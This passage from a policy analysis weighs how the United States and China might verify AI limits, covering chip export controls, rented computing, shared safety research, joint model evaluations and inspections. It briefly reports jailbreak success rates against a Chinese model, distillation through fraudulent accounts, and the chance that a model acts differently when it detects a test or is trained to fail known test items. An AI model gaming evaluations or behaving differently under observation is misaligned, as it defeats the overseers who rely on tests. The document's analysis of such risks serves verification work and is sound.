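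Even accurate values would go out of date. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year. With the same inspectors, p in the invented case would fall from 80% to 68%, and the American gain would fall from 2 to about −1.5. The parties would have to strengthen the checks or renegotiate the terms. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets it exposes, so the full burden of stronger checks would be greater.

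Finally, the formula treats each country as a single decision-maker. Suppose the president puts L at 100 but just over a third of the Senate, enough to block a treaty, puts it at 150. At medium inspection, the president sees a gain of 2 and those senators see a loss of 1. Opponents can also raise the standard during the talks. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven. Daley sees both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty that Washington and Moscow signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the tests that required inspections.

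Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in a rival state can also make an agreement more likely, because it makes other governments less certain that the rival will cheat. They may then risk a deal, but only with extensive monitoring, so the inspected side still has to accept exposing its secrets.

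## Offering chips, hosted computing or a share of AI's benefits

Chinese officials protested against American chip controls in Geneva in 2024, and Xi asked for looser ones in September 2026. The obvious package would therefore give China access to chips in exchange for a verified limit on AI. American analysts disagree about whether China would keep such a deal or use the chips to exceed the limit.

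### Trade the controls or tighten them first

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023 because he thought they might keep China away from frontier AI. By the spring of 2026 he thought they had failed, since Chinese developers were only about six months behind. In an interview with The Wire China, he said he would not give up the controls unilaterally and that talks could begin with them in place. But he would consider loosening or removing them if a safety pact required it.

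Under his pact, both governments would review AI models before release and control how developers release them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Neither would allow open-weight frontier models, which anyone can download, run and modify. His most urgent worry is that criminals and terrorists will get such models, and he thinks Beijing shares it. He expects other countries to go along because none has an AI industry independent of both the United States and China.

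This rule, like any rule on releases, would be easy to check, but it would not show American officials what the Chinese army was running in private or how carefully Chinese reviewers had tested a model. Those gaps matter less if the aim is to keep dangerous models away from terrorists than if it is to restrain the Chinese state.

Mallaby's evidence that China might agree comes from an eight-day book tour of four Chinese cities, where he had about 30 conversations about AI. People at research institutes and technology companies raised AI safety without prompting. He had expected indifference, because friends from the Biden administration had told him that Chinese people did not think about technology as a source of catastrophe. His trip is decent evidence against that generalization, and he claims little more for it. But he was promoting a book about Demis Hassabis, the safety-minded head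 of Google DeepMind, so his audience was not a random sample. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster. He also does not report anyone offering to accept inspections in return for chips.

Washington might also make concessions for something China would do anyway. One Chinese chief executive told Mallaby he was unsure how much longer his company could keep its models open-weight. Mallaby responds that Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home and still let companies release an open version abroad, where it would mostly disrupt Western systems. If so, the promise worth bargaining for is one to limit releases abroad.

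McGuire estimates almost the same gap, eight months, but draws the opposite conclusion. He sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle American chips or make their own with American technology. He calls any agreement made now "impossible to verify" and recommends pressure, alongside a narrow safety dialogue that leaves export controls off the agenda. He thinks the American lead could then grow to 18 or 24 months, and that China would be more likely to keep an agreement because it would fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch it cheating.

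The AI developer Anthropic takes a similar position in *2028* (2026), which puts the achievable US lead at 12 to 24 months and argues that engagement with China on safety works best when the United States is far ahead. It adds that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. That last argument applies whether or not China signs an agreement. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit if they had fewer chips. Neither Anthropic nor McGuire bases the size of the lead on a calculation.

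To estimate roughly how long the strategy might take, suppose tighter controls cut the pace of Chinese progress to half the American pace from November 2026. The lead would grow by six months a year, reaching 18 months in July 2028 and 24 months a year later. If the controls slowed China by only a quarter, the lead would not reach 18 months until 2030. Anthropic expects AI to have transformed economies and militaries by 2028, so on these figures Washington would still be building its bargaining position when it most needed the agreement.

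A longer lead would, however, give inspectors more time. In the earlier example of a secret Chinese program running at a quarter of the normal pace, an 18-month lead instead of an eight-month one would give inspectors 66 months to find the program rather than 26. Selling chips shortens that time. If extra chips let the program run at half the normal pace, inspectors would have only ten months to find it before it was too late to preserve an eight-month lead.

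These numbers support McGuire's warning about loosening controls. They give less support to his claim that nobody could verify a deal today. That claim is persuasive for a deal that bans secret military research, but much less so for Mallaby's ban on open-weight releases. A wider lead would also not be enough by itself to get inspectors into Chinese data centers.

McGuire expects a frightened Chinese government to negotiate, but it could instead spend more on its own chips or cut off minerals that American industry needs. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that controls may speed up China's development of advanced chips and make future controls less effective. Triolo, the consultant who explained what an incident channel would require, objected to the tone of Anthropic's paper. Domino Theory reports that he thought publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft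 and loopholes would make technical talks on safety harder, and that Anthropic had not explained how the talks would survive.

Bessent agrees with Anthropic on the value of being ahead. He told CNBC in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China had the lead. The events of November are weak evidence for both sides of the argument. Washington tightened its controls on the 16th. Two days later Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen, and after their talks on the 19th China said both countries had promised more cooperation on AI. The tighter controls did not end the dialogue, but they did not produce an offer of verified limits.

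The United States might also become less willing to accept limits. If it had a two-year lead and a nervous rival, a president would have to explain to Congress why American companies should accept any cap, and McGuire does not suggest an explanation.

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, opposes both a trade and a grand bargain. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he says Washington should reject "chips for safety" now, as it did in 2024. He thinks China has begun to take extreme risks seriously for its own reasons, so the two governments can hold narrow talks about testing without US concessions. This is a good reason not to offer concessions for talks, but a weaker one against offering them for inspections, which would reveal Chinese secrets even if China agreed about the risks.

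The controls may also be weak leverage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to widespread smuggling and to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that built a competitive model cheaply by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. The paper predicts that developers will work around any single point of control. In response to this kind of argument, Anthropic argues that finding better methods takes a lot of computing, because researchers have to run experiments. Chinese companies still behave as if chips are scarce. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year before, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

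Washington has a reason to use the leverage soon if Chatham House is right that it is shrinking, but a reason to wait if McGuire is right that China's lack of computing will hurt more as models grow. Chatham House does not discuss trading the controls for verification, and would add others, such as limits on who can use frontier models through the cloud.

### What Washington got for the H20 and H200

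The United States has already traded away some of its chip controls for money. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At the time, these were mainly H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that in December 2025 Trump announced he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% fee.

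The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company could ship China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States, and the shipments could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, and independent testers in the United States had to examine the chips. Washington collected the 25% as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

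None of these conditions limited what China could train or let anyone into a Chinese data center. Even these modest conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The deals also gave Beijing little reason to accept foreign inspectors in return for H200s, since Chinese companies could get the same chips by paying a surcharge.

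They did break with American practice. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that the United States historically never treated export controls as bargaining chips, and that the law reserves them for national security and specific foreign policy aims. Trading them for verified limits would fit that law better than trading them for revenue, since the United States would get some security in return. But critics could fairly ask why a signed agreement with China would make it safe to sell a chip that was considered too dangerous to sell a year earlier.

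China then bought fewer chips than the policy allowed. In November Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's wish to build its own chips, The Straits Times reported. But CNA reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, despite demand from Chinese technology companies. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An earlier report in The Information suggested that total approvals might stay below 200,000, and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for running finished models and American ones for training, which a verified cap would restrict.

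Chinese companies want American chips, but their government is afraid of depending on them. A designer who values a chip offer by what Alibaba would pay will overestimate what Beijing would give up for it. If Beijing mainly wants independence, it might value chipmaking equipment more. But equipment is also a much more dangerous concession, because China could use it to keep making chips after the United States stopped selling them.

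On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue. The company gave no reason, although its China business was under heavy political scrutiny. This is an awkward precedent for a negotiator offering chips, because Washington can license a sale but needs Nvidia's cooperation and Beijing's import approval for the chips to arrive.

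### The restrictions of 16 November

Until November 2026, American rules covered the sale of advanced chips but not remote access to them. Chinese companies could therefore rent computing, usually in Southeast Asia, on chips they were not allowed to buy. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way.

The new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a license when a supplier knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. This applies to data centers anywhere in the world, and existing ones above that amount have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand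 and Brazil, unless the user is an American company that reports each month.

The licensing threshold is low compared with the computing needed to reach a cap of 10²⁶ calculations. The government measures a chip by its total processing performance, which combines its speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800 and the threshold is a total of 12 million, so a Chinese company could rent about 760 H200s, at one site or several linked sites, before the supplier needed a license. At the chip speeds used earlier, that many chips would take more than ten years to reach the cap.

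This changes what Washington has to offer. Before November, a promise of rented computing would have been worth very little, because Chinese companies could already rent it without American permission. Now they need that permission. The rule requires a license and does not ban the chips, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses, so officials could approve applications for sites that accept monitoring. Katten also notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Licenses are the most obvious concession, and Bessent, who has led much of the dialogue on AI, runs a department that helped design the rule governing them.

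Rented computing could be worth a lot to China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that it could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If the rule cut off that whole quarter, restoring it would increase China's remaining computing by a third. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five or six times Nvidia's annual rate of licensed sales to China, though some of the lost sales would be to other customers in the newly restricted countries. Nvidia expects no overall loss because it has other buyers waiting. So withholding the chips may cost the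 United States little, while offering them to China would leave fewer for other buyers.

Beijing, however, may see an offer to restore rented computing as a demand for concessions in return for something it had until last month. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting the critical minerals gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks China needs to stop the spiral of new controls. If she is right, Washington could offer as little as a promise not to add more controls while inspections continue.

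Beijing would have to believe that the United States would keep its promise. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes technology measures just before meeting Xi, and that the Commerce Department was under pressure over smuggled chips. The timing may have been a bargaining tactic or a response to a domestic scandal. Either way, China has learned that it can lose access three days before a summit. Concessions that are easier to withdraw are safer for the United States but worth less to China.

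### Chips for Peace

An earlier proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), tried to build an agreement around access to computing. It borrowed the idea from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to international rules on nuclear energy. The proposal was mainly for the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries. They would also coordinate export controls so that countries outside the agreement could not get around it. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

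O'Keefe left open whether non-democracies could join. Even if China could, expulsion would be a weak threat against it. Most countries cannot make advanced AI chips and would lose a lot if members cut off their supply. But China has its own chip industry and already lacks legal access to the best American chips, so expulsion would only return it to roughly its present position.

The enforcement would also require too much trust between these two rivals. Each government would regulate its own companies, while an international body and the other members reviewed its work. O'Keefe concedes that this works best if private companies do most of the development and governments supervise them in good faith. It gets harder if armies build their own systems or governments protect a favored company.

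His ideas for sharing benefits carry over better. He lists subsidized use of AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing for running them, help building domestic capacity, and cash. He also warns that a country could leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and models. For a deal with China, that risk probably matters more than the generosity of the offer.

### How much control each offer leaves

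The table applies O'Keefe's warning to five possible offers.

| Offer | What China would gain | Main risk to the United States | Can Washington withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for older chips | Computing it owns and can use for anything | China uses the chips for forbidden training | Only future deliveries |
| Chips with location checks or usage monitoring | Computing it owns, with restrictions | China moves the chips or defeats the device | Partly, if the chip needs regular permission to run |
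| Computing rented from monitored sites | Training capacity abroad | Trained models leave the site, and chips in China become free for other work | Yes, but not the models already trained |
| Access to earlier American models | Abilities its own developers lack | Developers copy the models | Online access, but not downloaded models |
| A share of AI income | Money | Beijing spends it on chips or weapons | Only future payments |

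Selling older chips is simple, but they can still pose a risk. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, the unit in which Epoch AI counts computing power. If China has 10% of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, the 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong would increase its computing power by almost a third. At the speeds used earlier, they could reach the 10²⁶ cap in five days.

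Suppose Washington released 600,000 chips in six equal batches, each after a clean inspection. After the first batch, China would have 100,000 new chips and would lose the other 500,000 if caught cheating. After the fifth, it would have 500,000 and only 100,000 left to lose. Its incentive to comply would therefore shrink as its ability to break out of the agreement grew. A permanent right to buy chips would avoid that problem, because chips age and Chinese companies would keep wanting newer ones, but China's computing capacity would then keep growing for as long as the agreement lasted.

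Location checks address the narrower problem of where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill that was moving through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay where the government has authorized them. In a bargain, such a check could show that licensed chips had not left a declared data center for a secret one, but not whether they were being used to train a forbidden model at the declared site. Monitoring how a chip works could do more if the two sides trusted the device, but O'Keefe doubts that anyone yet knows how well such mechanisms would resist a well-resourced government. The United States could easily withdraw a chip that stopped working without American permission, but that control would confirm Chinese fears of backdoors.

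Renting leaves the United States and its partners with the most control. If Washington sold China 200,000 chips and then caught it cheating, China could still use them to reach the cap every two weeks for as long as the chips lasted. If China were renting the same chips in Malaysia, the operator could cut off China's access that day. The operator would also have records of how much computing each customer had used, which is much of what inspectors would want to know. However, Chinese companies would keep any models they had finished, and they would have to trust a foreign operator with their secrets.

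A less obvious risk is that rented computing frees up chips at home. A company that moves work from 100,000 chips in China to rented ones in Malaysia can use the chips in China for something else. Monitors in Malaysia could report full compliance while a forbidden training run took place in Inner Mongolia. Rented computing is therefore a good reward for accepting inspections in China, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

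The value to China of access to older American models depends on how their age compares with the American lead. If China is eight months behind, a year-old American model is worse than China's own models, so the offer is worth almost nothing. A four-month-old model would be useful, but it would also show Chinese developers abilities they would otherwise reach four months later. If the lead were 18 months, even a year-old model would be six months ahead of China's. This concession would therefore be worth more if McGuire's strategy widened the lead first.

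How the United States provides the model matters at least as much. It could cut off online access at any time but could never take back a file that Chinese developers had downloaded. Online access would still let developers distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of already doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Limiting the number of questions would reduce the risk but also make the offer less valuable.

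Money carries the least military risk of the five, because it has to be spent on chips before it can help train models. One percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would have been about $1.2 billion. At the unofficial Chinese price for H200 servers, that would buy around 10,000 chips, which is few compared with the stockpile in Hong Kong. The United States could pay each quarter after a successful inspection and stop if one failed, so it would never lose more than a few months' payments.

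O'Keefe proposed cash mainly for poorer countries, and a US president would struggle to defend paying Beijing. Money currently goes the other way. If licensed sales resumed at the old rate of $2.4 billion a quarter, the 25% tariff would bring Washington about $600 million a quarter. Waiving the tariff while inspections continued would share a little income with China without sending it American cash, but it would also encourage Chinese companies to buy more chips.

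## Offering shared safety research and joint model evaluations

A method for stopping AI models from helping terrorists make a pathogen would protect Americans even if only Chinese developers used it, whereas chips that the United States sells to China could end up in a secret training run. Several analysts therefore want the two countries to share safety research whether or not they agree on limits. To be useful in a verification bargain, the sharing would also have to make inspections easier to accept or help each side check on the other.

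### What the two countries could exchange

The table runs from the least revealing exchange to the most revealing.

| Exchange | Who gains | What leaks | What it proves about compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risks | Both | What each side fears | Nothing |
| Test methods | Mostly China, whose developers have tested less | Ways of getting the best performance out of a model | Nothing, but each side can interpret the other's later results |
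| Test results | Mostly China, because many American models are closed | Weaknesses that an attacker could use | Little, because developers choose what to report |
| Safety techniques | Both, if developers use them | Methods that also make models more useful | Nothing |
| Supervised access to models | Whichever side cannot otherwise study the model | Answers that developers could use to train a copy | How one model behaved on one day |

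Officials can describe a risk without revealing how any model works. Unofficial talks have already produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls the glossary a modest contribution, but the kind that survives political disruption.

Test methods are more sensitive. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), Christina Knight and Scott Singer suggest sharing how to run a test but keeping its contents secret. In one type of test, people with different levels of training work in a secure laboratory, and researchers measure whether an AI model helps them make a dangerous substance faster than published papers would. The two countries could compare laboratory rules and the harmless substances used as stand-ins without revealing how their experts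 get the model to help. China would probably learn more from this exchange than the United States would. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that Chinese developers acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not yet adopted them systematically.

The US government already has many evaluation results for Chinese models because it can download and test them itself. Knight and Singer cite US government research on DeepSeek's R1-0528. Standard jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, drew harmful responses from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. Chinese evaluators cannot download closed American models. If the two countries exchanged results, China would therefore learn more about released models, while the United States would learn mainly about models that Chinese developers had not yet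 released.

Knight and Singer would share safety tools that work outside the model, such as content filters and usage restrictions, but not techniques that require access to its inner workings. This rule protects trade secrets but leaves out much of what open-weight models need, and almost all Chinese models are open-weight. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filter, so a safeguard that survives downloading has to be part of the model itself.

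Supervised access, in which one side's experts question the other's model while the developer watches, is the hardest to imagine at present. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of distilling American models, an accusation China called groundless. A few hundred supervised questions would give Chinese developers much less to copy from than the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic complains about, but a president would still have trouble defending supervised access in Congress.

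### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, a colleague of Singer's at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, regardless of what the other does. They would meet to warn each other about new threats and share ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. China could also explain how it registers and tests models, since it has regulated AI in more detail than the United States has.

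Sheehan doesn't expect the Americans to believe Chinese officials who say they are testing for a risk. But he thinks that experts who talk at length can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about the risk. Without this information, each government will assume that its rival is ignoring safety to move faster. The talks would therefore give Washington evidence of what Chinese officials understand, but not evidence that any developer has complied with a limit.

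He also offers a rule of thumb for what to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. McGuire estimates that models double in capability every four months. If both men mean the same thing by capability, a 2% gain is worth about three and a half days of progress, which might be tolerable because it is a small part of an eight-month lead. Ten such techniques would be worth about five weeks. If "25% safer" means a quarter fewer dangerous failures and the effects multiply, they would also eliminate about 94% of the failures.

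Nobody can measure either number that precisely. The gain in capability can also be much larger than expected. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, improved both safety and performance. A safer model may also attract more users. If it fails a quarter less often but people use it a third more, the total number of failures stays the same.

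Some techniques could also serve purposes that Americans oppose. Sheehan said in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) that the United States would not help Beijing test its censorship systems. But a method that reliably stops a model from explaining how to make nerve gas might also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Sheehan insists that the dialogue must not be used to trade safety work for looser chip controls. He expects safety work done as a half-hearted concession to fail, and he would leave the dialogue if Chinese officials want only that trade.

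Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander take a similar position in their Brookings commentary. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and compare how they test for and reduce three dangers: offensive cyber capabilities, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The experts would share what they know without requiring anything in return. Agreed red lines or restrictions on releases might follow, but only after the two sides had gradually built some trust.

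MacCarthy and Schonander would leave export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda because either issue could sink the talks. They would discuss how to secure open-weight models, which they call an unsolved technical problem, but would not press China to stop releasing them. Beijing would see that pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and Washington does not restrict such releases either. McGuire's narrow dialogue would also aim for some limits on AI development, which MacCarthy and Schonander reject as too much like arms control.

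MacCarthy (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, which he wrote alone. He wants authorized auditors to test every model before release against common standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. American websites that host models would have to refuse foreign open-weight models that lacked a certificate. Talks about risks would be the first step toward this system. The plan would give China a concrete reason to accept outside testing, because the alternative he foresees is a US ban on Chinese models. He cites an analyst's report that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

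### Which research leaks least

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assessed four areas of research for four risks: cooperation might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. They concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations. They considered only the risks, so their ranking does not show which area would do the most good.

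Verification research is a good candidate for sharing because a way to confirm how much compute a training run used need not help anyone train a better model. Sharing it still carries some risk, because researchers who design a monitoring device may need to know how the other country's chips work, and one side could hide a flaw in the device that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders who find flaws.

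Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of risks to test for before release. Sharing them reveals little when they record what both sides already know. But governments can use the drafting of international standards to favor their own companies.

Among shared infrastructure, software for running tests is often harmless, but a computing center built for safety research could also be used to train dangerous models. Evaluation research is risky to share partly because testers look for ways to get the best performance from a model. For example, telling earlier models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. Sharing a technique like that would also show the other side how to get better results from its own models.

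This complicates the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects from the official dialogue. A joint list of dangers to test for is a protocol, but if the two countries show each other how to find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, they are doing some of the riskiest work in the comparison.

### Testing one model together

Suppose the two governments agree that no developer may release a model that can break into a power grid's control system without human help. A Chinese company wants to release a new model, and American and Chinese experts test it together.

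The two sides first need to choose the tests. If the company whose model is being tested chose them, it could leave out any attack that the model can carry out. If the Americans chose them, the tests might reveal which attacks Washington fears and which weaknesses it knows about. The two sides could build a large common pool of attacks on invented networks and draw from it at random on the day of the test. Suppose the model can carry out 5% of the attacks in the pool. A draw of 20 would include none of them about 36% of the time, while a draw of 100 would include none less than 1% of the time. But the company could train its next model to fail those 100 attacks whenever testers try them, so the two sides would need to keep adding new ones to the pool.

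The result also depends on how hard the testers try. The model might complete 5% of the attacks when given plain instructions and 30% with the best prompts and tools. If the agreed threshold is 10%, it would pass only the first test. The Americans would want to use their best methods, but the Chinese testers would see those methods and could use them on other models.

The two sides then need somewhere to run the model. If it ran on the Chinese company's machines, the Americans could not be sure which model was answering, but running it on American machines would require the company to hand over its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That matters little if the company plans to publish them soon, but an American company with a closed model would never send its weights to Beijing. A third country could host a sealed machine that both sides had inspected, and both could watch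 the operator erase it afterward.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, show why the location matters. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, money and model access it depends on. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. American experts who wrote tests and sent them to a Chinese data center would be in the same position, however good their tests were.

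A successful answer in a joint evaluation could be a working cyberattack, so the two sides may prefer to take home only the score. But a score alone could mislead them, since a model that refuses to attack gets the same zero as one that cannot. The difference matters because users may be able to train the refusals away once the weights are public. A team from both countries could read the answers in the room to tell refusal from inability, and leave the text there.

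Finally, the Americans need to know that the model the company releases is the one they tested. Software can calculate a short fingerprint from the model's weights, which changes if anyone alters them. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and compare fingerprints. If it only sells access online, outsiders cannot see the weights, so the company would need a device in its data center that records which model is running. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, says properly designed systems can keep records of this kind that reveal tampering, and that cryptography can prove facts to an outsider without exposing weights or data. But a joint test of a model sold only online would then require monitoring hardware, which joint testing might have seemed to avoid.

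A matching fingerprint would not prove that a model is safe, because the same weights can do more damage when a user gives them better hacking tools, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, concludes that a one-off certificate is not enough and that testing has to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

### The models nobody tested

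Even a perfect joint evaluation would reveal nothing about a model that the company or the Chinese army did not submit. Suppose Washington believes there is a 30% chance that China is secretly training a forbidden model, and that the declared model has a 90% chance of passing whether or not it is. A pass should then leave Washington's estimate at 30%. If a government hiding a model would make sure the declared one passed, a pass should raise the estimate slightly, to 32%.

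A joint evaluation can help verify a rule about releases, but not a cap on training. Strong results might make inspectors suspect that the developer had exceeded the training cap, but the developer might instead have found better methods.

To find untested models, outsiders would have to look at chips, power and staff, or work inside the companies. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators continuing access to AI companies' training systems, which would give them a better chance of noticing an unlisted model, but only at companies that admitted them. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that China's rules give outside evaluators no such continuing role.

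### Joint tests so far

There is no public record of American and Chinese government institutes testing a model together in 2025 or 2026. The closest precedents come from an international network of AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024 without China. Adan and colleagues count three published joint tests by the network.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint test of AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools. The participants were institutes and government offices from Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and treated the models' scores as secondary. The same nine participants had earlier tested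 whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry.

These governments are friendly, but they divided the work unequally. Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan researchers ran any model. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Neither Beijing nor Washington would be likely to accept Kenya's role in a test led by the other.

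China has been building up its own AI testing. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for seven kinds of serious risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a research academy under China's industry ministry has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 assessments. Having its own evaluators would make China a better partner because they could challenge American methods.

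Some Chinese experts also want to connect this work with foreign testing. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai lab and chairs a Chinese working group on AI safety standards, has called for exploring how countries could recognize each other's evaluation results, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes joint evaluations and joint attempts to break models' safeguards under controlled conditions, followed later by mutual recognition. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the report. But it excludes military AI and does not represent the views of the participating institutions, so it is only weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

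### Can small exchanges lead to inspections?

Supporters hope that these exchanges will build habits and tools for later verification. People who have compared test methods for two years would at least know what to ask for in an inspection. Even McGuire, who thinks nobody could verify an agreement with China today, said in remarks reported by VOA that dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

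The exchanges seem less suited to being traded for inspections. In the invented case from earlier, China needed a concession worth at least 1.2 to accept medium inspection. Shared safety techniques might be worth that much to China, but Sheehan and the Brookings proposal would offer them without conditions, which gives China no extra reason to admit inspectors. Making the techniques conditional would not help much, because Washington would have to threaten to withhold them, leaving Chinese models more useful to terrorists who might attack Americans. If Washington caught China cheating, it could stop sharing new techniques but could not take back those it had already shared.

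Recognition of test results would be a better concession because Washington could withdraw it. If a certificate kept Chinese models available on American platforms, Chinese companies would have something to lose by breaking the rules. That access would still be a small reward for admitting inspectors to a military site, and it would matter only to companies that want American users.

Critics who worry about losing know-how have a strong case against sharing the best ways to draw out a model's abilities and against open-ended access to models, but a much weaker one against common definitions or published monitoring designs. Bucknall and colleagues' comparison suggests starting with verification research. This research could help a bargain even if neither side offers it as a concession, because a monitoring device that reveals less could make a concession unnecessary. Chinese officials might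 also trust the device more if their own engineers had helped design it.

This kind of work has a Cold War precedent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union held the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988 to develop and test seismic methods for checking compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. But they had signed that treaty in 1974, so the scientists knew what they had to measure. American and Chinese engineers would have to begin without an agreed limit. They might spend years perfecting a way to count training calculations, only for their governments to agree on a rule about model releases instead.

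## Offering mutual inspection of data centers

To find a model that its developer never submitted for testing, inspectors need access to the data centers where the developer could have trained it. China would have more reason to admit American inspectors if its own inspectors could visit American data centers on the same terms. Washington would then be offering China access rather than chips or money.

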